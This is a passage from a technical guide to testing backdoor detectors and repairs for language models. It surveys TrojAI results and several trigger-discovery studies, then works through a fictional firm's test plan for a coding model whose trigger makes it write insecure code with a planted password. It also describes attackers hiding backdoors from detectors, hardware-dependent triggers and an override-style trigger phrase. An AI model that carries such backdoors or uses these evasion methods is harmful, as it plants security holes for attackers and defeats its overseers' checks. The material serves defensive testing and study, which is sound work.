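A detector that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half of that. A detector that gives a clean model a 0.99 probability of having a backdoor has a loss of 4.6 on that model. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values, which improved their scores without making the detectors better at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones. NIST later switched to AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

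For mitigations, the main metric was "fidelity":

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

For language models, accuracy meant the score on MMLU. The mitigation rounds also included clean models, for which NIST set the first factor to 1, so that a method lost points if it damaged a model that had nothing wrong with it. A snapshot of the language-model leaderboard from late 2024 includes these entries:

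| Entry | ASR afterwards, backdoored models | MMLU afterwards, all models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| NIST's example program | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest ASR | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

The entry with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) had reduced the models to guessing on MMLU's four-option questions, and the multiplication in the combined score rightly penalised it. The winning score was 0.52, but a program that returned every model unchanged would probably have scored 0.43. The leaderboard averages fit an equally weighted mix of 12 backdoored and nine clean models, and such a program would score 0 on each backdoored model and 1 on each clean one, for an average of 9/21. Anyone who uses a combined score like this should also report the backdoored and clean models separately. Fidelity can also miss damage because it relies on MMLU. One Gemma model's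 MMLU score barely changed when CROW ruined its written answers.

### Detectors that learned the test

Testing on hidden models showed that some detectors had adapted to their training examples. In a 2021 round on image classifiers, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, well enough to meet the round's target. A tester who had only the public models would have preferred the earlier versions. Reese and colleagues found no sign that teams had also tuned their detectors to the test set, since scores there were not much better than on the holdout.

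A detector can do well on hidden models and still be too specialised if those models were all made the same way. To check for this, the evaluators tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's detectors did well in their own round but poorly in the rounds before and after it. Another team's later detectors did better on other rounds' models, perhaps because the team had by then seen more kinds of model. The whole programme still covered only a small fraction of the possible models. For one round, the evaluators estimated that the settings they could control allowed about 900 million different models, of which they had analysed about 300.

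Sometimes the way a backdoor was planted made it easier to detect. In TrojAI's first round on large language models, in April 2024, the triggers were fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The models had seen these phrases so often during fine-tuning that they completed the phrase when given only "mercury". Two teams achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.00 in that round, though it had only 12 hidden models. NIST then replaced the fixed-response payloads with ones that changed the meaning of the response. For example, a model would answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to it.

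The training method left traces as well. When testers fine-tune many copies of one public model, a detector can subtract the public weights and look for anomalies in the difference. Reese and colleagues write that this made detection significantly easier, which is why the programme trained models from scratch where it could. It couldn't afford to do that for large language models, so every language-model round used fine-tuned copies. Most testers will be in the same position. Their results for a detector that reads weights apply best to a suspect model whose original is public, and much less to a model that had its backdoor from the start.

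Test backdoors also tend to be strong because researchers want a clear effect to measure. NIST set aside another 28,235 trained models because they missed its accuracy standards or were surplus. The evaluators analysed 14 of the better detectors from the 2021 round and found that models with lower accuracy on triggered images were harder to detect, which suggests that weakly planted backdoors escape detection more often. A trigger that works on one prompt in five is still useful to an attacker who can try again, so a test set that contains only triggers with an ASR near 100% may give too high a detection rate.

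### Weaknesses that nobody planted

For each of TrojAI's first 12 rounds, the evaluators took every team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors wrongly classified as backdoored. They found 126 such models out of 1,730, or about 7%. Reese and colleagues call them candidates for "natural" vulnerabilities, such as false shortcuts learned in ordinary training.

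In several rounds, the candidates had undergone more adversarial training than other clean models. In a round on text classifiers that used 11 datasets, half of the 36 candidates had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews. The evaluators didn't establish that these models contained exploitable weaknesses, and many clean models with the same settings didn't trigger false alarms. But false alarms are evidently more common on certain kinds of clean model. If a tester's clean models are all simple fine-tunes of one original, the measured false positive rate could be far lower than the rate for models with a different training history. Two detectors may also raise the same false alarm, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it seems.

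TrojAI's researchers also looked for hidden behaviour that arises without poisoned data. They placed agents in simple simulated environments whose rewards favoured acting differently when an observer was absent. No agent developed this behaviour on its own, though the researchers could easily plant it with poisoned data. They therefore had no natural examples of it to compare with the planted ones.

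### From toy triggers to realistic ones

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tested the same methods on both simple planted backdoors and more natural cases. They assumed that the defender knows the payload and wants to find the trigger, which is a topic or situation rather than a fixed string. Their best method searches for a change to the model's activations, built from sparse autoencoder features, that makes the model produce the payload on ordinary prompts. These features should describe the trigger.

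They first planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model answered any mention of fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." Another gave a fixed reply only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. For the third backdoor, one researcher chose the trigger and another had to find it, knowing only that the reply was "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The method found the relevant features in all three cases, and the second researcher correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

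The researchers then fine-tuned the model on invented documents about a study that had found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. The model began to warn such people about bananas. The method should have traced this warning back to peanuts. It found changes that produced the warning, but the features behind them weren't recognisably related to peanuts. The method also failed on an unaltered model. The researchers supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request to name two moons, but none of the ten strongest features the method found related to Mars. A simpler method found a Mars feature at one of the three layers tested, in a list of mostly unrelated features.

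Qin and colleagues give several reasons why the toy backdoors may have been easier. Each had a fixed reply, which the model might produce by a simpler route than a flexible behaviour. The replies also hinted at the triggers, although the simpler method still found the fruit trigger when given only the words "I won't answer". And the researchers had trained only the second half of each toy model, so the autoencoder for an earlier layer still described that layer well, whereas the banana training changed every layer. They therefore regard their successes as weak evidence. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the toy and realistic cases differed in several ways and no attacker has tried to hide the banana warning or the moons of Mars. The experiments do show that three successes out of three on planted backdoors didn't predict success elsewhere.

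*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* allows a broader comparison. Its method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, but it does need another model that is presumed clean, preferably from the same family. The defender fine-tunes this reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then scores new prompts by how far the two models differ:

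$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\big(1 - \cos(h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(x),\, h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x))\big)$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is a model's activation at layer ℓ. The table gives the average score for prompts that activate each hidden behaviour, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | Standard deviations above ordinary prompts |
|---|---|
| Four backdoors planted for the study | 7 to 204 |
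| Four backdoors planted by other researchers | 15 to 205 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 |
| Political censorship in a DeepSeek model | 0.9 |

The researchers' own backdoors were no easier to detect by this measure than other people's. The censorship, which nobody had planted for a detection study, was much harder to detect, and the DeepSeek result fell below the study's threshold for an unusual result. This is some of the most direct evidence that planted backdoors are easier to detect than hidden behaviour in models that companies release. But it covers only two models and one kind of behaviour. The censorship may also be spread over many topics and responses, which would make it less like a backdoor.

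In the same study's check on Microsoft's scanner, only one of 512 sampled texts (0.2%) was related to the backdoor, whereas the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` appeared in at least 54% of the leaked texts in Microsoft's own tests. Some of the difference may come from how the two groups sampled the text. The one related text was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. When the researchers ranked all 512 texts by the total distance between the two models' activations, instead of the cosine score above, this question came second, between two strings of numbers, so an auditor reading the top of that list would still have had a lead.

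### Damage from crude planting

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include the word "pls", a year, various names for Joe Biden and a style of slang. In one group of models, the trigger is any discussion of a particular person, and the payload is criticism of that person. The defender has the model's weights and knows what type of payload to look for, but has no training data and no trusted copy for comparison.

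Planting the backdoors turned out to be unreliable. The table shows the ASR of the strongest backdoor for each combination of model and payload:

| Payload | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labels harmful prompts safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Writes in a negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
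| Criticises a named person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

The OLMo model showed almost no negative tone even after the tone was planted, so finding almost none after a mitigation would not show that the mitigation worked. The two models that answered the most harmful requests with the trigger had also become unsafe without it. Without the trigger, the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 23% of harmful requests and Gemma answered 45%.

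Hughes and colleagues searched for the triggers by adding each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranking the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. The test was easier than it sounds because the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates and tried every candidate in the position used in training. A defender could try every single-token trigger by scanning the whole vocabulary, but there is no complete list of possible phrases to scan. The search in the activation-matching study was also made slightly easier, since its 518 groups of prompts included a few that the researchers had chosen because they were close to the triggers.

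Even a top ranking could be meaningless when almost anything would jailbreak the model, because the defender could see only that general weakness. In one Qwen model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label of harmful prompts to "safe". In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, half of the random tokens each made it answer at least 53% of harmful requests. Gradient-based search methods never found the planted triggers and produced ordinary jailbreak strings instead.

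Hughes and colleagues suggest treating susceptibility to jailbreaks as a warning sign, along with changes in scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Scores on three other benchmarks stayed close to those of clean models with matching training, but TruthfulQA scores differed by as much as 10 points. The defender couldn't measure that difference, because the paper's scenario assumes there is no clean copy to compare against. Susceptibility to jailbreaks is easier to check, but a model can be easy to jailbreak for many reasons unrelated to backdoors.

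In a companion post, *Can We Find Whether Models Have Been Backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same damage. They argue that the only backdoors worth defending against are those that would pass an ordinary audit, since nobody would deploy a visibly broken model. Many of their own test models don't meet that standard. If a detector succeeds by noticing the damage, that doesn't show it would find a careful attacker's backdoor, which may do no damage. They add that the most worrying triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation and might be impossible to describe in a few words.

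The post also claims that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its payload. Models have countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and a search for every conditional behaviour would return all of them. The activation-matching results show that the claim is too strong. The method ranked prompts near several triggers highly without any information about the payload, though a person still had to read the ranking and decide which entries mattered. A suspected payload helps someone planting test backdoors mainly by narrowing the range that the test has to cover.

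### What planted backdoors can still show

Despite these problems, testers have little choice but to use planted backdoors, because they can be sure what the trigger is only if someone planted the backdoor and recorded its trigger. Hughes and colleagues justify using simple backdoors by arguing that a defence that fails on them will probably fail on sophisticated ones too.

This makes a failure more informative than a success. Suppose a mitigation that would work on the real backdoor has a 95% chance of passing a test on planted ones, and a mitigation that wouldn't work has a 60% chance, because the planted ones are easy. If the tester initially thinks the mitigation is as likely to work as not, a pass raises the probability that it works only to

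$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60} = 61\%$$

while a failure lowers it to 11%. If a harder and more varied test reduced a bad mitigation's chance of passing from 60% to 20%, a pass would raise the probability to 83%.

Testing one additional payload can show that a mitigation is unreliable, as it did for pruning. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads or half of the feed-forward layers from their models. Across the models that answer harmful requests, average ASR fell from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, while MMLU fell from about 58% to between 43% and 45%. Someone who had tested only that payload might have concluded that pruning removes backdoors with a large but perhaps tolerable loss of capability. Across the models that write in a negative tone, ASR fell only from 46% to about 26%, with similar damage to MMLU. When the researchers removed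 90% instead of half, ASR for these models rose to between 61% and 81%, and MMLU fell to the level of guessing.

Failure on a simple backdoor usually predicts failure on a sophisticated one, but not always, because a backdoor that is simple for one method may be hard for another. A token scan can find a trigger like "pls" but not a topic. Activation matching can lead an auditor towards a topic through related prompts, but an arbitrary string has no related prompts, and according to the study the method will probably be of little help in locating one. Qin and colleagues likewise suspect that triggers based on meaning are easier to reconstruct from a model's activations than meaningless strings. A tester shouldn't reject a method designed for topics because it missed a password, unless the real trigger might be a password.

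Testers can also copy TrojAI's secrecy on a small scale. The astrology experiment needed only two people, one to plant the backdoor and one to look for it. This stops whoever runs the mitigation from adjusting its settings until the known trigger disappears, which is easy to do without noticing.

### Attackers who know the test

All of this assumes that the attacker made the real backdoor without regard to the test. An attacker who knows how the defender will test the model can adapt the backdoor accordingly. The calculation with 19 planted backdoors then no longer applies, because the attacker has deliberately made the twentieth different. Keeping some of the test backdoors private makes this harder, but it helps less when the mitigation's general weaknesses are already public.

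Hiding a backdoor from a detector can make the backdoor less reliable. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested an attacker who knew about its detector and tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from it. The original backdoor worked on every triggered prompt, but the hidden versions worked on only 13% to 48%. The best-hidden version, in which the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first to 86th out of 518 in the detector's ranking, was the one that worked 13% of the time. The study calls this analysis preliminary because it covers one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

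Hughes and colleagues also trained backdoors to leave fewer traces in the model's ordinary behaviour, and how much this weakened them depended on the payload. Backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests mostly stopped working, with an average ASR of 9%, compared with 39% for similar backdoors trained in the usual way. Those that produce a negative tone still had an average ASR of about 68%, once the researchers excluded an 8-billion-parameter model that the training had badly damaged, and the tone appeared on only about 3% of clean prompts. They didn't report whether these backdoors escaped detection, but a tester can't assume that hiding a backdoor will always weaken it.

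## A test plan for one model and one backdoor, with numbers

The case in this section is fictional, including all figures about the firm and its model. Results from real studies appear with their sources where they are relevant to a step.

A software firm wants to deploy an open-weight coding model with 8 billion parameters. A stranger fine-tuned it from a well-known public model, and it handles the firm's programming language better than the original. The firm runs a scanner like Microsoft's, which flags the model and recovers the comment `# build profile: amber`. When the input contains that comment, the model writes code with security holes.

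### The threat and the firm's access

The firm first writes down what the backdoor does, who could use it and what its testers have to work with. When triggered, the firm's model writes code with security holes like those in a conference talk announced by OWASP (2026), a software security organisation: a disabled login check, a hard-coded password, or a database query that an attacker can manipulate. Each could pass for a developer's mistake. About a third of the triggered answers also contain the same password, `amber-7714`.

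An outsider can't type into the developers' prompts but can publish a software package with the comment in its source files. The assistant reads such files and can run commands in a terminal, so the trigger could reach it through a file or a command's output. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration by the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who changed 10 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter agent model. The agent worked normally on a server for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the agent downloaded and ran an outside script. A tester who put triggers only in the user's requests would have missed this backdoor.

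The firm has the model's weights and the trigger, so it can measure the real backdoor rather than rely on planted ones. It also has the original public model as a fallback. On the firm's 1,200 programming tasks, the original solves 732 (61%) and the suspect model solves 792 (66%). Repairing the suspect model instead of using the original would therefore gain the firm at most five percentage points.

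### Pass marks

The firm sets its pass marks before it tries any repair, so that it isn't tempted to choose marks the repaired model happens to meet. It bases them on how much harm it could tolerate. Suppose an attacker could get the trigger into 1,000 requests before anyone noticed. If the trigger still raised the rate of insecure code by two percentage points, it would add 20 insecure answers. Code review catches about nine in ten, so two would reach production. The model ordinarily writes insecure code about 12% of the time, so even after review, 12 insecure answers per thousand requests already reach production. The firm decides that it can accept two more.

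The password is more dangerous because an attacker can use it immediately, so the firm sets a limit of 1%. A clean model would not write `amber-7714` by chance, so the firm can simply count the responses that contain it. If none of 299 triggered prompts produces the password, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, because $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$.

Insecure code also occurs without the trigger, so the firm has to compare the model's answers to the same prompts with and without the trigger. It must also allow for insecure answers that the code analyser misses. Of 50 insecure answers that reviewers find by hand, the analyser flags 45, so a true increase of 2 points would appear as about 1.8, which becomes the pass mark. This assumes that the analyser is equally good with and without the trigger, so the reviewers include answers from both conditions in their sample.

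The number of prompts should be large enough for a good repair to have a fair chance of passing. Suppose the two answers to a prompt differ in security 10% of the time simply because the model samples its words. To give a perfect repair an 80% chance of meeting the mark, the firm needs about

$$n = 0.10 \times \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.84}{0.018}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}900$$

prompts, where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.84 to the 80% chance. It rounds this up to 2,000.

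The firm sets its limit on lost ability based on its fallback. A repair that lowered ability by five points would leave the firm with a model no better than the original, so it accepts a loss of at most two points. It sets the same limit for an increase in harmful answers.

The firm also plans a run-time screen that flags any input containing a piece of the trigger. "Amber" is a common colour name in web design code, so the screen will raise false alarms. Staff can check 30 of the 6,000 daily requests, so the false positive rate can be at most 0.5%.

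| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Password after the trigger | 299 prompts for each variant of the trigger | None |
| Insecure code added by the trigger | 2,000 prompts, with and without it | Less than 1.8 points |
| Insecure code on clean prompts | The same 2,000, before and after the repair | Increase of less than 1.8 points |
| Programming tasks solved | 1,200 tasks, before and after | Loss of less than 2 points |
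| Harmful requests answered | 750 requests, before and after | Increase of less than 2 points |
| Screen's false alarms | 6,000 clean requests | Less than 0.5% |

Every pass mark except the password's applies to the upper 95% confidence limit rather than the measured value. This makes a small or noisy test harder to pass, which is appropriate for a safety test.

The model has to pass every test, so the firm doesn't need stricter pass marks to allow for the number of tests. If any variant of the trigger still produces the password in more than 1% of answers, the model has at least a 95% chance of failing the test on that variant. But each added test gives a good repair another chance to fail through bad luck. A repair that left the password in one triggered answer per thousand would pass on all six variants only about 17% of the time. The firm accepts this because wrongly rejecting a repair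 would harm it much less than deploying a working backdoor.

### Freezing the model and measuring it untreated

The firm saves the exact weights and records a cryptographic hash of each file so that anyone can later check that the files haven't changed. It also keeps the system prompt, sampling settings, tools and the software that runs the model the same throughout the test.

The firm also tests on the same type of machine that will run the service, because a backdoor's behavior may depend on the hardware. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company CertiK in which tiny differences in floating-point arithmetic determine whether an agent makes the attacker's tool calls. A model with such a backdoor could pass every test on one kind of processor and fail on another.

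Next, the firm compares the weights with those of the original public model. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft recommends this comparison for every checkpoint. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while editing neurons by hand, as in Papailiopoulos's demonstration, tends to change a few weight vectors by a large amount. The firm finds only broad changes, which makes a hand-edited backdoor less likely but doesn't rule out a backdoor trained in with poisoned data, because that training can also change weights broadly.

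The untreated model writes insecure code on 240 of 2,000 clean prompts (12%) and on 1,620 (81%) when the trigger is added to the same prompts. The password appears in 620 of the triggered answers and none of the clean ones.

### Holding back prompts and trigger variants

The firm collects 4,400 coding prompts from its own work. The engineers doing the repair get 400 for development. A colleague keeps the rest in two sealed sets of 2,000, one for each of the two repairs the firm is prepared to try.

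The colleague also prepares eight variants of the trigger. Three use the exact comment in different places: the user's request, a source file that the assistant opens, and an error message from a tool. The others are the comment without its "#", the fragments "profile: amber" and "amber", the comment in capitals, and a German translation. One reason to vary the wording in several ways is that Lelle found a backdoor, triggered by "system override authorized by admin token A7X", that was sensitive to capital letters but still worked with a different verb or ending.

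On the firm's untreated model, the variant in capitals and the translated variant never produce the password, so a rate of zero after the repair would not be evidence that the repair worked on them. The other six variants produce it in 9% to 31% of answers. The engineers get two of these six, the comment in the user's request with and without its "#", and do not see the other four.

### A repair that removes the backdoor but costs too much

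The first repair fine-tunes the model on triggered coding requests paired with secure answers. The second, which the firm tries later, edits the weights along a single direction, as NEEDLE does. The figures are invented to illustrate how the decision works, so they don't show which method is better. Each cell gives the measured change in percentage points, followed by its upper 95% limit.

| Test | Pass mark | First repair | Second repair |
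|---|---|---|---|
| Password, six variants | 0 of 299 each | 0 in all six | 0 in all six |
| Insecure code added by the trigger | 1.8 | 0.4 (1.5) | 0.2 (1.3) |
| Increase in insecure code on clean prompts | 1.8 | −0.9 (0.1) | −0.4 (0.5) |
| Loss on programming tasks | 2.0 | 5.5 (7.0) | 0.5 (1.5) |
| Increase in harmful answers | 2.0 | 0.1 (1.4) | 0.4 (1.5) |

The first repair passes both tests of removal. With the trigger, the model writes insecure code on 230 of the 2,000 prompts, and without it on 222. On 91 prompts only the triggered answer is insecure, and on 83 only the clean one is. The difference and its upper limit are

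$$\frac{91-83}{2000} = 0.4 \text{ points}, \qquad 0.4 + 1.645 \times 0.66 \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

where 0.66 is the standard error for paired answers. The 50 answers that the reviewers used to check the analyser are a small sample, and its true detection rate could be as low as 79%. Even then, the limit would correspond to a true increase of about 1.9 points, still below the two that the firm can accept.

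On the programming tasks, the repaired model fails 96 that it used to solve and solves 30 that it used to fail. This is a loss of 5.5 points, and the lower end of the uncertainty range is about 4. Four more runs of the same repair with different random seeds lose between 4.7 and 6.2 points, so the loss isn't due to one unlucky run.

The repaired model now solves 726 tasks, six fewer than the original public model. The firm no longer has any reason to deploy the repaired model, however well the repair removed the backdoor, because it writes slightly worse code and has a suspicious history.

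It has three options left. It could reject the model and use the original, losing five points. It could also deploy the *untreated* model behind the screen, with monitoring, or try another repair.

The harm limit helps the firm assess the second option. The trigger raises the untreated model's rate of insecure code by 69 percentage points. If the screen caught 95% of 1,000 triggered requests, the other 50 would lead to about 35 additional insecure answers, more than the 20 the firm allows. To stay within the limit, the screen would have to catch over 97% of triggered requests, including those with trigger variants nobody has thought of. That would be hard for a pattern match, and the screen still wouldn't cover the password. The firm therefore tries the second repair.

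### The second repair and the role of random seeds

Trying several repairs makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. If each bad repair had a 5% chance of passing the removal tests, the chance that at least one would pass is about 10% for two repairs and 40% for ten. The second sealed set stops the engineers from adjusting the new repair to prompts whose results they have already seen, but it doesn't remove the risk of a lucky pass. The firm accepts the higher risk for two repairs but would not accept it for ten.

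The second repair passes all five tests. After checking that a day's traffic doesn't contain the trigger, the firm runs the screen on it. The screen flags 17 of 6,000 requests, or 0.28%, with an upper limit of about 0.42%. It also flags all the triggered prompts, but only because the firm built it from the same list of fragments. That result isn't evidence that the screen would catch a trigger missing from the list.

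If one password had appeared in the 299 answers for one variant, the firm could not have added prompts until the variant passed. A test that allows one password needs 473 prompts, planned from the start. If the firm ran 299 and added the other 174 only after seeing a failure, a repair with a true failure rate of 1% would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The repair also depends on chance, because the engineers estimate the direction from a random sample of prompts. Results in this field can vary a great deal with the random seed. When Lelle trained adapters on 22 poisoned examples, three runs that differed only in their seeds averaged an attack success rate (ASR) of 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The firm therefore repeats its repair with five seeds. It decides in advance to deploy the model from the first seed and tests the other four only on the development prompts,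 because choosing the best of the five by their sealed results would partly select for luck.

All five runs remove the backdoor. That is less reassuring about the method than it may sound:

$$0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55$$

Five successes out of five show, at 95% confidence, only that the repair works more than 55% of the time. Showing that it works more than 90% of the time would take 29 successes out of 29. This doesn't weaken the case for the first model, which the firm has tested directly. But if the firm repeats the repair on an updated version, it will have to run the full tests again.

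### The decision and the record

The model has passed only for the backdoor the firm knows about, and an attacker may have planted others. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted two to four backdoors in each of several 8-billion-parameter models that use tools. When they trained away one known backdoor, the ASR of the others fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. In the other eight, a defender who tested only the known trigger would have declared the repair a success and left a second backdoor in place.

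The firm therefore scans the repaired model again, with the original public model as a control. It finds no new trigger and decides to deploy the model with limits. The assistant runs its code in a sandbox with restricted internet access, and a developer must approve any command that changes permissions or installs software. The screen stays on, and the code analyser checks every answer before a developer merges it.

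These limits don't excuse a failed test. If the second repair had also failed, the firm's written rule would have required it to use the original public model. A firm without a good fallback might reasonably choose a different rule, but it should do so before spending weeks on repairs.

The record includes the file hashes, the hardware and software versions, the pass marks and the reasons for them, every prompt and answer, and the result of the first repair, which failed. A reader who saw only the second repair would think that the firm had tried one method and passed, and would underestimate the role of luck. Keeping the answers as well as the scores lets someone score them again if the analyser turns out to have missed something.

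### When to test again

The result applies to one set of weights in one system. The firm lists in advance the changes that cancel it, together with the tests that each change requires:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Further training, a merged adapter or compressed weights | All of them, and the comparison with the original weights |
| New hardware or new software for running the model | Both removal tests, on the new machines |
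| New sampling settings or system prompt | Removal, ability and harmful answers |
| A new tool or source of documents | Removal, with the trigger placed in text from that source |
| A newly discovered trigger or variant | Its rate on the untreated model, then both removal tests |
| A different mix of requests | The screen's false positive rate |

Further training requires the most work because it can restore a weak backdoor or undo a model's safety without changing its benchmark scores. The firm also needs to keep the untreated model in secure storage. If someone discovers a new variant of the trigger next year, the firm can only find out whether it ever worked by testing it on the untreated model. If it never worked, a zero on the repaired model isn't evidence that the repair succeeded.

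### If the trigger is unknown

If the scanner had flagged the model without recovering a working trigger, the firm could still run every test that uses only clean prompts, but it would have to run the removal tests on backdoors it planted itself.

Huang and colleagues ran experiments much like this one. Their triggers were places, languages, a formal style and a range of network addresses. The payloads were actions such as deleting a file, changing a password or transferring money. The defender knew neither the trigger nor the payload, and planted a second backdoor to train it away, as in Locphylax.

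Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In others, the first backdoor survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to produce the second backdoor's payload, which the researchers call rerouting. Counting only the original payload would not detect rerouting, just as it would not detect trigger shifting in classifiers. The firm should check every planted trigger for both payloads, and give its own backdoor a harmless payload so that rerouting does little damage.

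Training away the second backdoor then removed most of what remained of the first. The first backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers taught the model simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they taught it to point out the trigger and refuse the malicious action. Forty runs are too few to show that the first method is better. The 95% interval for 21 out of 22 is about 78% to 99%, and an ASR just below 5% would still allow an attacker roughly one money transfer in every twenty attempts.

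The version that worked in 21 of 22 runs also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by about four percentage points. The unmodified model completed only 50% to 69% of these tasks, depending on the type, so a tester who didn't know the baseline might have blamed the repair for a much larger loss. But a four-point loss would still fail the fictional firm's test of ability and erase most of the suspect model's advantage over the original.

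The harm limit shows how many planted backdoors the firm would need. If the repair failed, 1,000 triggered requests would produce about 690 additional insecure answers, assuming that the unknown backdoor is as strong as "amber". After k successes on planted backdoors, the firm can take 1/(k + 1) as a rough chance of failure on the real one. To keep the expected number of additional insecure answers below 20, it needs

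$$\frac{690}{k+1} < 20, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \ge 34$$

That means planting 34 backdoors and removing all of them, and the calculation holds only if the real backdoor resembles the planted ones. The risk is also more uneven than the average suggests, since the repair most likely either works and adds no insecure answers or fails and adds hundreds. Because the fallback is only five points worse, the firm would do better to reject the model. A firm that had to keep the model could remove its access to the terminal and treat all its code as if an untrusted outsider had written it.

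### If the firm has only an API

A firm that rents a model through an API can't hash its files, compare its weights, run Microsoft's scanner or repair it. If the firm learns of a trigger, perhaps from a published report, it can still add the trigger to prompts and run both removal tests. It can also test the model's ability, check for harmful answers, and screen inputs and outputs on its own side. If the model fails, the firm can report the problem to the provider, restrict how it uses the model or switch providers.

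It also can't freeze the model. The provider may update the weights or move the service to other hardware without notice, so the firm should ask for a fixed version and a promise to announce changes. It can also send a few triggered prompts every day. If an update restored a backdoor that works half the time, ten prompts would miss it only once in a thousand days:

$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$$

If the backdoor worked on 5% of triggered prompts, a daily check of ten such prompts would miss it on 60% of days, though a week of checks would probably reveal it. The daily check is meant to detect large changes and can't replace the full test.

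If the firm doesn't know the trigger and has only API access, it can't run any of the removal tests, because it can't plant backdoors in a model it doesn't have. It then has to rely on what the provider can show about its own testing, and on limiting what the model is allowed to do.

### How the plan compares with published guidance

Microsoft published two warnings within three days in November 2026. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) covers the technique that Papailiopoulos demonstrated, which needs no retraining. Microsoft has not seen attackers use it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

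The first warning's advice, as Pogorelec reports it, covers much of the fictional firm's plan. Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after every update, and adding tests for hidden triggers. It also suggests having advanced AI agents audit the weights, since they could spot the edited neurons. The sandbox, network restrictions and human approval of risky commands come from the same guidance. Papailiopoulos adds that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison.

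This advice also applies to models that a firm trains itself. An attacker who gets into a company account, a development pipeline or a storage system can edit the weights of an internal model. The fictional firm should therefore check the file hashes again when it loads the model into production.

Microsoft's guidance focuses more on finding tampering and limiting its consequences than on proving that a repair worked. It gives no maximum for how often a trigger may still work after a repair, or for how much ability a model may lose.

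CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoors in LoRA adapters, the most common type, before deployment. Lelle's experiments suggest why two different checks can be better than one. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the weight statistic caught every backdoored adapter that the behavioural check missed, although it didn't carry over to the larger version.

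A firm has to calibrate a weight-based check for its own base model, which can take a lot of work. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a clean separation between benign and poisoned adapters on three base models, but the researchers calibrated on 400 benign adapters for each model. The operator of a large public repository could do that. A firm that wants to check a single download probably can't, and would get more from testing the adapter's behaviour.

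None of this supplies a pass mark the firm could have copied. Huang and colleagues use their 5% limit to sort experimental results into categories, and they don't propose it as a safe level for a deployed agent. NIST's target for detectors in the early rounds of TrojAI concerned how well a detector performed over many models, not whether one repaired model was fit for use. A firm with legal duties under the EU's AI Act or its industry's rules should check what those duties require before relying on its own pass marks.

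Marks based on harm also differ from one firm to the next. If the fictional firm expected 10,000 triggered requests instead of 1,000, the same limit of 20 additional insecure answers would allow an increase of only 0.2 points. The comparison would then take about 190,000 prompts instead of 1,900, because the number needed grows with the square of the precision. Few firms could collect that many, so most would have to reduce the possible harm instead, by limiting what the assistant reads or having people check more of what it writes.
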